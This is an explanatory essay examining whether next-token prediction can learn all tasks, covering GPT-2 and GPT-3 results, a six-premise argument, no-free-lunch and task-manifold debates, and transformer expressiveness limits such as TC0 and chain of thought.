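# Can next-token prediction learn all tasks?

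## The claim and the argument for it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using next-token prediction. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. Models trained this way can translate, calculate, summarise and answer questions, though developers don't write a separate program for each task. Some people infer that a large enough model would learn every task, or nearly every task. Others disagree and have invested on that basis, according to the headline of an article in the publication Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

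### Tokens, prediction and loss

A token is a short string of characters, often a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's model GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues made these tokens by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The model can handle any string because every byte also has its own token.

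The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

A model that predicts next tokens therefore also assigns a probability to every possible text. The measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise at the true next token:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

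The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A token that the model gave probability 1 has zero loss, and in bits, each halving of the probability adds one.

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Denmark" and continues with the tokens "is", "Copenhagen" and a full stop, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses on these tokens are 1, 2 and about 0.32 bits, an average of about 1.11 bits per token. If further training raises the probability of "Copenhagen" to 0.5, the loss on that token falls to 1 bit and the average falls to about 0.77. Learning a fact about geography has lowered the model's loss, even though it was given no separate geography task.

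Training repeats one step many times. The procedure computes the loss on a batch of text, works out how a small change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would alter that loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies 999 training examples. This convenience helps explain why *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, describes next-token prediction as the most widely used task of its kind. To produce text, the trained model picks a token according to the probabilities it predicts, adds it to the text and predicts again.

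### Pretraining, post-training and in-context learning

Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was pretrained on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. Post-training covers all later training. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers are scored and its weights are adjusted according to the scores. The argument examined here concerns pretraining. Chatbots on sale today have been through both phases, so their successes are not by themselves evidence of what prediction alone achieved.

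A model can also do a task without further training, using a description or examples in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues distinguished a zero-shot setting, with only an instruction, from a one-shot setting, with one worked example, and a few-shot setting, with as many examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. In one test, GPT-3 had to restore a word with a random space or punctuation mark between its letters. It succeeded in 8% of cases with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards, whatever the number of examples. The name "in-context learning" can mislead, since the examples may teach the model something new or only help it recognise a task from pretraining. Brown and colleagues meant the term to cover both.

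### Tasks as texts to be continued

An older system for a single task estimates the probability of an output given an input. A system for many tasks needs one more piece of information, because the same English sentence might call for a translation, a summary or a reply. Radford and colleagues therefore wrote the goal as

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$$

and pointed out, following earlier work by McCann and others, that language can express all three parts. Instruction, input and output become one string of tokens, and the output is the end of that string.

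For translation, the prompt holds several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and ends with a new English sentence and an equals sign. If the model has picked up the pattern and knows the languages, the most likely continuation is a French translation. For arithmetic, the prompt can be "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:" and the correct continuation is "124". For question answering, the prompt may include a document containing the answer, or only the question, in which case the model has to rely on what is stored in its weights. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the options, adjusting for length on most tests, so the model did not need to write anything.

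Such patterns also occur in ordinary text. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on web pages, one of which quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French, "parfum". A model that predicts "parfum" has translated a word, even though nobody wrote the passage as a translation exercise. The cue for a task can be just as informal. To get summaries, the researchers put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. Without this cue, GPT-2's score for summaries fell by 6.4 points on a combined measure, though even with it the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

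### From GPT-2 to "massively multi-task learning"

The GPT-2 paper contains an early version of the argument in two steps, the first of which is mathematical. If a training text consists of an instruction, an English passage and its French translation, supervised training for translation would count the loss only on the French tokens, while next-token prediction counts it on all of them. A model that makes the loss on every token as low as possible also does so for the French tokens, so the best possible predictor is also the best possible translator of such texts. Radford and colleagues called this setting somewhat toy-like and noted that the problem becomes whether training can get near that optimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

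The second step extends the argument from clearly laid-out exercises to text from the open internet. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) speculates that a model with enough capacity will begin to infer and perform the tasks shown in natural text "in order to better predict them". OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), concludes that if such tasks are a subset of language modelling, performance on them should rise with more computing power and data.

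GPT-3 was a test of that expectation. It had 175 billion weights, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The table compares the two models on tests that both papers used. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with human reference translations, and F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer. Higher scores are better on both.

| Test | GPT-2 (Radford and colleagues) | GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues) |
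|---|---|---|
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 32.6 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions), % correct | 4.1 | 29.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a document), F1 | 55 | 85.0 |

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in its training data as well as its size. The GPT-2 team had filtered out non-English pages, which left about 10 megabytes of French, whereas 7% of the words in GPT-3's training data were in languages other than English. Some of the gain in translation must come from this additional text. The arithmetic results are harder to attribute to a change of data, because Brown and colleagues trained smaller models on the same mixture. The largest model, given examples, scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition, while the next largest, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. Copying explains little of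 this. A search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found 17, and the wrong answers often had a forgotten carry, an error more typical of calculation than of lookup. With five digits, however, even the largest model's accuracy was only 9 to 10%. Later models have long since surpassed these figures, but the steady gains from the same simple objective made the argument persuasive.

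The best-known short statement of the idea comes from Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI. He wrote in *Some intuitions about large language models* that next-word prediction on large data is "massively multi-task learning". He gave examples of what a model would need in order to predict the next word in different sentences. It needs world knowledge to complete "The capital of Denmark is", and it needs to add to complete "3 + 8 + 4 =". If a film reviewer mentions laughing the entire time and then writes "the movie was", the model needs to judge sentiment. His slides, *Intuitions on language models*, end the list with "millions more". Most of these are tasks that no person would think to set. In a sentence about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, the model has to recall the year 2017 for one token and predict a comma for the next. Wei also suggested that some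 words may be impossible to predict.

He also described the overall loss as a weighted sum of the losses on all these tasks, which need not improve together. When the loss drops from 4 to 3, for example, the model's grammar may already have been perfect, and all the improvement may be in mathematics. Rare tasks have little weight in the sum. If a task accounts for one token in a million, and the model's loss on each of those tokens is 10 bits higher than necessary, the excess adds only 0.00001 bits to the average.

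### The argument in six premises

None of these authors claimed that prediction will learn all tasks. To get from their observations to that conclusion takes six premises:

1. Every task of interest can be written as a sequence.
2. A sequence model can represent the tasks.
3. Low loss requires doing the tasks found in the data.
4. Training at feasible scale gets there, rare tasks included.
5. What is learned carries over to tasks absent from the data.
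6. Recorded data reach across the tasks that matter.

Here, a task is a rule that specifies which outputs are good for which inputs, with a standard of success. Premise 1 applies to more than words. *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* (2024) describes a model trained to predict the next token, with each image represented as a string of 256 tokens. The researchers could then pose different visual tasks through the prompt. Premise 2 is true if some setting of the weights, in a network of a size one could build, makes the predicted tokens correct answers, whether or not anyone knows how to find that setting.

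Premise 3 links prediction to competence. A model can lower its loss for a while by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but the premise is that these gains run out, and past some point the model can predict the answers in an exam key only by working them out. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, still held that pretraining by prediction works, but granted that the simple explanation of why it works is incomplete. Premise 4 adds that the finite data and computing power of real projects are enough. It has to hold for the one-in-a-million task as well as for grammar, although failing at such a rare task barely affects the loss.

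Premise 5 extends the argument to tasks outside the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, leaves open how much of the model's success came from new learning. It says the model probably learned to unscramble words at test time, but must have learned translation during pretraining. A popular defence of the premise is that tasks form a manifold, a smooth surface inside a much larger space, and that a model that knows enough points on it can fill in the ones between. *High-Dimensional Manifolds and the Rationality of Next Token Prediction* (2026), a personal blog post, makes a similar argument about a manifold of human knowledge rather than tasks. François Chollet also thinks in terms of manifolds, but he argues in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* that language models mostly reapply small programs they have memorised.

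Premise 6 is about the record of what people have written down, photographed or logged. Brown and colleagues listed the lack of video and physical interaction among the limits of their approach, and expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually have to be combined with other methods. How much the record must contain depends on premise 5. The further skills carry over to new tasks, the fewer tasks the record has to include, and if it included every task, skills wouldn't have to carry over at all.

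### Three readings of the conclusion

"Next-token prediction can learn all tasks" may mean that a suitable model exists, that training finds it, or that the trained model also works on new tasks. These claims are easy to confuse, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Five-digit addition shows how the three readings differ. On the existence reading, the question is whether any setting of GPT-3's 175 billion weights adds five-digit numbers correctly. A proof could settle that without anyone training a model, and for tasks in general this reading needs only premises 1 and 2. On the training reading, the question is whether pretraining arrives at such a setting. In 2020 it had not, since GPT-3 scored only 9 to 10%, but a suitable setting might still have existed. This reading also needs premises 3 and 4. On the coverage reading, the question is whether the model could add five-digit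 numbers if all five-digit addition were removed from its training data, and whether it could do other tasks that resemble nothing in the data. Only this reading also needs premises 5 and 6, and it is what people usually have in mind when they speak of all tasks.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, similarly treat approximating the distribution of past data and solving tasks nobody has posed before as different objectives. A model can achieve the first without the second because the loss is an average over recorded sequences. A sequence that never occurs in the record adds nothing to that average, so even a perfect loss does not by itself determine what the model will do when given that sequence.

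## What "all tasks" and "manifold" can mean

The coverage reading is about tasks missing from the training data. To judge it, we need to know what counts as a task, how many tasks there are, and what it would mean for a new task to lie between two old ones.

### Functions, distributions and environments

Researchers define a task in at least three ways. The simplest definition is a function $f:X\to Y$, which gives one correct output for every input. In chess, the input is a position and the output is the best move. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) uses families of such functions, for example the path of a cannonball at each possible launch speed. A function doesn't specify how often each input occurs, and it allows only one correct output, although some chess positions have two equally good moves and most sentences have many good translations.

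Defining a task as a joint probability distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs and outputs fixes both problems. *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks* (Ramesh, Mao et al., 2022) defines image-recognition tasks this way. For chess, the distribution could come from a database of games, with more weight on common positions and probability spread over several moves in each. This definition also suits next-token prediction, which approximates the distribution of recorded sequences. But success then means only matching the recorded data, so a model that perfectly matches a database of club players' games makes their mistakes as often as they do.

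Reinforcement learning uses an environment with a reward. The system takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and a reward $r(s,a)$ scores the result. In chess, the opponent's replies are part of the environment, and a win earns a point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this idea to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They meant every computable environment. An environment has consequences and a standard of success, but it may not include a record of good play to learn from, and its reward omits anything nobody thought to score.

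### Why "all" cannot be literal

There are too many tasks of even the simplest kind for any model to learn them all. One example is answering a yes-or-no question about a string of 44 bits, which is short enough to fit into three GPT-2 tokens. There are $2^{44}$ such strings, about 1.76 × 10<sup>13</sup>. A rule can answer each string independently, so specifying an arbitrary rule takes $2^{44}$ bits, one for each string. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which is about 9% too small to store one arbitrary rule, and there are $2^{2^{44}}$ possible rules. Each extra bit of input doubles the storage required, so a network with ten times the parameters could store an arbitrary rule for strings only about three bits longer.

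A prompt can supply some of the missing bits, since the weights don't need to store a rule that the user writes out. A million GPT-2 tokens carry at most about 15.6 million bits, which is enough to list the answers of any rule on 23-bit strings but about a million times too few for 44-bit strings. A rule with a short description needs far fewer tokens. "Is this number prime?" specifies the answer for all 17.6 trillion 44-bit numbers in a handful of tokens, provided that the weights already hold a procedure for testing primes. The counting argument therefore excludes only rules without a short description. Nearly all rules are of this kind, but hardly anyone would want a model to apply them, except for long lists of arbitrary facts such as a phone book.

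In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun held that human intelligence only seems general to humans. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains and AI models approximate Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory), and that such an architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun answered that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two positions are compatible,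 because Hassabis was describing what an architecture could do with unlimited resources, while the counting argument applies to any model actually built.

### No free lunch

Counting limits what a model can store, and the no-free-lunch theorem limits what it can learn from examples. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no rule on the eight strings of three bits, and training reveals the answers for six. Four rules fit those six answers, one for each way of filling in the last two. Whatever a learner predicts for the last two strings, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, it scores 50% on those two strings, the same as random guessing.

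David Wolpert proved the general result in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For any two learning methods A and B, there are, loosely speaking, as many rules on which A does better as rules on which B does. The theorem gives all possible rules equal weight, counts only errors on cases outside the training set, and needs an error measure such as a plain count of mistakes. Practitioners often choose the method that does best on held-back examples. Under these assumptions, always choosing the method that does worst on them would work just as well on average.

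The usual reply is that real tasks have structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, put this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. If one draws a string of $n$ bits at random, then

$$P\big(K(x)\le n-k\big)\le 2^{1-k}$$

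so at most about one string in a million has a program that is 21 or more bits shorter than the string. An average over all rules is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Real data look quite different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many datasets far below their raw size. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and networks designed for vision still learned rules from them that provably carried over to new cases. GPT-3 strongly preferred number sequences with simple formulas, and even language models with random, untrained weights leaned the same way. Earlier, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), the researchers had shown that a free lunch exists if simpler rules are likelier, although their ideal learner is computable only in the limit.

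Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agreed that nobody has to believe all rules are equally likely, but denied that this settles which learner to use. Even if some rules are more likely than others, a learner does well only to the extent that its biases match those likelihoods. In his view, proofs based on simplicity simply assume this match. The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues are evidence that the match exists, at least for the sort of dataset that people collect. That is enough to stop the theorem from refuting the claim that one model can learn a great many real tasks. But a defender of that claim still has to say what structure the tasks share, and the manifold is one proposal.

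### From data manifolds to task manifolds

A set is a manifold of dimension $d$ if every small enough piece of it can be flattened, without tearing, into a piece of ordinary $d$-dimensional space. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, so latitude and longitude are enough to locate a place on it. According to the survey *Manifold learning* (2023), the manifold hypothesis is that data with many coordinates come from a distribution on or close to a manifold of much lower dimension.

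A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. If a camera circles a cup while taking pictures, the points lie on a closed loop, which has one dimension. If a lamp also moves up and down, they lie on a two-dimensional surface. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives similar examples with lighting, camera views and speech sounds, and attributes the low dimension to the constraints of physical law.

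Language fits the manifold picture less well. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, examined the list of numbers that represents each token at a language model's input. On a manifold of dimension $d$, the number of tokens within a small distance $r$ of a given token grows like $r^d$, so plotting the logarithm of that number against the logarithm of $r$ gives a straight line with slope $d$. Robinson and colleagues looked for sudden changes in slope and found highly significant ones in all four open models they tested, including GPT-2. The local dimension also varied a great deal from token to token. Sharp curvature could explain some of the irregularities. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, had already suggested that real data is more likely to lie near several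 manifolds than near one, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes a manifold only within small neighbourhoods of meaning. These results concern tokens rather than tasks, so they don't refute a manifold of tasks, but they do suggest that smoothness needs testing wherever the points represent discrete symbols.

On a manifold of tasks, each point would be a whole task. A set of tasks becomes a task space only when it has a distance, a measure of how alike two tasks are. One option is to count the inputs on which two rules disagree. Ramesh and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that trained models predict. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, gradually turn one task into another while training a network on the changing task, and measure the length of the shortest path its weights can take. Their distance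 correlated strongly with how hard it was to fine-tune a model from one task to the other. These measures need not agree. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, used a distance that can be greater in one direction than in the other, and found that fine-tuning may fail to reach even a nearby task.

The manifold argument also needs smoothness. If $\theta$ stands for the coordinates of a task, a small change in $\theta$ should change the correct answers only a little:

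$$\text{distance}(f_\theta,f_{\theta'})\le L\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

Here $L$ is a fixed number that limits how fast tasks can change. Cannonball paths satisfy this limit, since a slightly faster shot follows only a slightly different path. A model that has learned the task at one speed can apply it at a nearby speed with only a small error. Some small experiments are also consistent with smoothly varying tasks. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), a model trained to trace rectangles arranged its internal summaries of the task on a smooth two-dimensional surface, with the dimensions matching the two side lengths.

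### How many samples a dense map takes

Smoothness helps little unless the dimension is also low. Suppose that the tasks fill a cube with sides of length 1, and that a model needs a training task within 0.1 of every point. In three dimensions, cutting each side into ten equal parts gives 10<sup>3</sup>, or 1,000, small cubes. With one training task in each small cube, every point is within 0.1 of a training task, measured along each side. In ten dimensions, this takes 10<sup>10</sup> tasks. If distance is measured in a straight line, even the best placement takes at least 3.9 billion tasks, because a ball of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions fills so little of the cube. Even if each of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens counted as a separate task, there would be too few to put one in each small cube in twelve dimensions.

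Ramesh and colleagues found that three dimensions preserved about 80% of the distances between models trained on parts of one image collection, but this doesn't establish the dimension of tasks in general. The covering calculation, on the other hand, is pessimistic because it assumes that a learner can use only closeness. Known structure can replace dense sampling. For example, if the answers varied linearly across the cube, 11 well-placed tasks would be enough in ten dimensions.

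A model can also fail on tasks outside the range it was trained on. In an example from Ousherovitch and Wang, a model learns from cannon shots at speeds between 30 and 60, then has to hit a castle that requires a speed of 65. An ordinary network's shot falls short. Infinitely many rules fit the training shots but differ at 65, so one can't tell from the data alone which is right. Ousherovitch and Wang's method learns how one task changes into another and applies the same change again, but they stress that it works only when the tasks are related in that way.

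### Chollet's argument from smoothness

In a 2017 essay for the Keras blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same geometry. He described a deep network as a chain of simple, smooth transformations that together map one data manifold onto another, much as a person uncrumples a ball of paper. Training by small adjustments works only if the transformations are smooth. Chollet wrote that a learnable mapping must also exist, and that the training data must be "a dense sampling" of inputs and outputs. Otherwise the network soon goes wrong on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network learning to send a rocket to the moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while engineers who know the physics need one or a few.

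Chollet was writing about examples within a single task. A dense map of tasks requires both enough examples of each training task and enough training tasks.

Chollet predicted that no amount of data would enable a deep learning model to turn a product description into the matching code. Language models now do this routinely, though their training includes post-training as well as next-token prediction. He was wrong partly because smoothness rules out less than it seems to. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so a large enough smooth network can reproduce any finite table of yes-or-no answers. Smoothness matters more for what a network does between its examples. Chollet also listed other obstacles, including mappings too complex to learn and a lack of suitable data, and the later text of *Deep Learning with Python* still calls smoothness a significant constraint.

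### Tasks with nothing in between

Writing style fits the manifold picture. Changing only a few words can make a letter slightly more formal or slightly shorter, and readers accept many versions. A model trained on both chatty and stiff letters can plausibly write one in between.

The idea of a manifold fits sorting, one of Chollet's examples, less well. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, so no training set covers them densely. Yet a short procedure can sort any list by comparing neighbours, swapping any pair in the wrong order, and repeating until nothing moves. The rules for sorting are also discrete, with no useful task halfway between ascending and descending order.

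Testing for primes is harder still. The rules "say yes if $n$ is prime" and "say yes if $n+1$ is prime" differ by two characters, but they never both give yes for $n$ above 2, because every prime above 2 is odd and the number after it is even. The obvious way to measure the distance between tasks, by how often their answers differ, hides this. Only 78,498 of the first million whole numbers are prime, so the two rules agree on about 84% of them, and a model that always answers no is right 92% of the time. By this measure, a model that has learned nothing about primes is close to one that can test for them.

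Parity tasks are a clear counterexample. Each one is to decide whether a 44-bit string has an odd number of 1s in a particular set of positions. Any two of these tasks disagree on exactly half of all strings, so sampling more tasks never gives a new one a close neighbour. Yet one short program can do them all if the prompt lists the positions, which takes only 44 bits. Their short descriptions give parity tasks the kind of structure that answers the no-free-lunch theorem, but they lack the smoothness that a manifold requires. The usual reply to that theorem therefore doesn't establish that tasks lie on a manifold. A model could learn the short program, but not by interpolating between neighbouring tasks.

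A more believable picture is many smooth patches, such as tone of voice or launch speed, with gaps between them. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses the phrase "latent task manifold" for the problems on which it trains a language model. It splits these problems into ever smaller groups until each looks like a single patch, and it explicitly doesn't assume one smooth surface for the whole. A model can interpolate within a patch, but to get from one patch to another it needs something else, such as a way of combining procedures it already has.

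### Narrower meanings of "all"

People who say "all tasks" usually mean a smaller set. Once someone names that set and a standard, task coverage can be defined as the share of the set that a system does to that standard. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general AI by scope, from anything at all to the important things that people can do, and by whether a system must do the tasks right away or only be able to learn them.

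The narrowest useful meaning of "all tasks" is the tasks that occur in human text. Premise 6, that the record covers the tasks that matter, is then true by definition, and skills have to carry over only to new cases of familiar tasks. But it leaves out whatever people do without writing it down.

Paid work is another set of tasks, not all of which are tasks in text. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do, and OpenAI's definition of general AI likewise refers to most economically valuable work. Employers and customers set the standard for success. But the set includes plumbing as well as bookkeeping, and Goldfeder and colleagues object that the list of tests would never stop growing.

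The set of everything a person could learn is wider still, because it includes trades that don't exist yet. A person may take years to learn a trade, and the effort changes them, whereas a model with fixed weights can learn one only from what fits in its prompt. Hassabis relied on this wider set when he answered LeCun, who had pointed out that people are poor at chess compared with machines. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, when there were no recorded games to learn from.

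## Whether a transformer can represent the tasks

Hassabis's reply to LeCun relied on the idea that AI models approximate Turing machines. Premise 2 requires something similar but more specific: suitable weights must exist for a network that people could build. For transformers, whether such weights exist depends heavily on whether the model must answer immediately or can write out intermediate steps first.

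A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds numbers that mark the token's position. The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, position $i$ computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each position $j$ it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average to its own vector:

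$$y_i=x_i+\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}Vx_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $V$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $j\le i$ means that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, as in GPT-style models. The feed-forward part is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token probabilities from the final position's vector. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, and the model uses the same number of layers for easy and hard inputs.

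### Approximating any continuous function

A large enough feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved the same for transformers. Let $f$ be a continuous function that maps sequences of $n$ vectors to sequences of the same shape, with inputs from such a region. Then for any error $\varepsilon>0$ there is a transformer $g$ with

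$$\Big(\int\lVert f(X)-g(X)\rVert_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon$$

The layers can be tiny, and only their number has to grow. But the length $n$ is fixed in advance, and the error is an average over the region, so $g$ may be far off on a small part of the region. Like smoothness, continuity is a mild condition for text because it doesn't rule out any finite table of answers.

The proof builds a lookup table. It cuts the region into small cubes of side length $\delta$ and treats $f$ as constant on each. Feed-forward layers round the input to the corner of its cube. Attention layers then give every token a number that identifies both the token and its whole sequence, so that "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". Further feed-forward layers turn these numbers into the right outputs.

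The table is so large that the construction takes on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers, where $d$ is the length of each token's vector. With one number per token, ten tokens and cubes of side 0.1, that is about 10<sup>11</sup> layers, whereas BERT, the language model in Yun and colleagues' experiments, has 12. Yun and colleagues showed that no construction can avoid this exponential growth if $f$ is known only to be continuous. The reasoning is the same as in the covering calculation, applied to inputs instead of tasks. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) proves that one attention layer plus a simple feed-forward network is enough under suitable conditions, but the network still has to store as many values. These theorems therefore prove that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone could build the network.

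### Letting the prompt choose the function

Yun and colleagues' theorem allows different weights for each function, but a chatbot uses the same weights for every prompt. A prompt can partly substitute for a change of weights. According to *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), adjusting a layer's feed-forward weights can exactly reproduce the effect of earlier text on a token's output, under a mild technical condition.

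*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a single transformer that can approximate any function whose rate of change stays within a fixed limit, given the right prompt for that function. These prompts are soft prompts, which are strings of vectors. Their values are chosen to make the proof work and usually don't correspond to words. A vector of arbitrary numbers can hold far more information than a token. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes the use of prompts to approximate discrete functions as unexplored.

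Two results from 2026 apply to untrained transformers. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer with random weights can almost surely approximate any function in a class of smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt, and that longer prompts improve the accuracy. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) proved that a fixed transformer can simulate any transformer of a given class when the vectors for its input tokens encode a description of the target. A transformer with random weights almost surely has this property too.

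These theorems strengthen premise 2 but give little support to the rest of the argument. If an untrained network can compute nearly anything with the right soft prompt, pretraining can't be what makes it universal. Users, however, need a model that does the task when they ask in a few ordinary words. Transformers can provably approximate any continuous function of a context and a query, but *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves that plain feed-forward networks with trainable activation functions can too. It concludes that the practical advantage of transformers must come from statistics or optimisation.

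### The limit on a single pass

The approximation theorem fixes the input length and lets the network grow. A deployed model is a fixed network that receives inputs of many lengths, and researchers usually study this case using circuit complexity. A circuit consists of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. These circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1.

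Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer reading $n$ tokens falls within TC<sup>0</sup> if it has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits. That is enough bits to point to any position, such as 20 bits for a million tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain the usual proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Small circuits carry out each operation in a layer, including the average over $n$ positions, which requires threshold gates. Stacking a fixed number of layers then gives a circuit of fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical, so more precision doesn't help much.

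If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, a single pass therefore can't solve certain problems exactly at every length, including systems of linear equations. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input length. Most theorists believe that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. Merrill and Sabharwal also pointed out that their bound applies only to large enough inputs, and not to a model that can read its own earlier output. A big enough network can still store the answers to all inputs of any one length.

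Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the fact that transformers process all positions in parallel, which also makes them quick to train. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar weakness. A single pass can still do quite a lot within the limit. They constructed a transformer that evaluates any TC<sup>0</sup> circuit written out in its prompt, so one fixed model can execute many different programs of this kind.

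### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E. Swapping the first two cups gives B A C D E. Moving the last cup to the front then gives E B A C D, and swapping the third and fifth gives E B D C A. If the first two moves happen in the opposite order, the row ends as A E D C B, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to find the final order.

A person would work through the moves one by one. A parallel method can merge neighbouring moves in pairs, because any two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one of the 120 possible rearrangements. Repeating this until one rearrangement is left takes 10 rounds for 1,024 moves and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of moves, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed. Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of problems solvable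 by circuits with two-input gates and a depth proportional to $\log n$. So if TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, as theorists widely believe, no transformer of fixed depth can follow lists of every length in one pass.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on this task, using new random examples throughout training. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that first wrote out the arrangement after each move did well.

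The benefit of written steps comes from reusing the written results, not from the extra information the steps give a model during training. Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the intermediate arrangements without letting them read those arrangements back before answering, and these models failed on the cups too.

The conjecture about TC<sup>0</sup> doesn't explain every such failure. If each layer merged pairs of moves, 12 layers could in principle handle 4,096 moves. A 12-layer model that fails on a much shorter list may be able to represent the parallel method but not have learned it.

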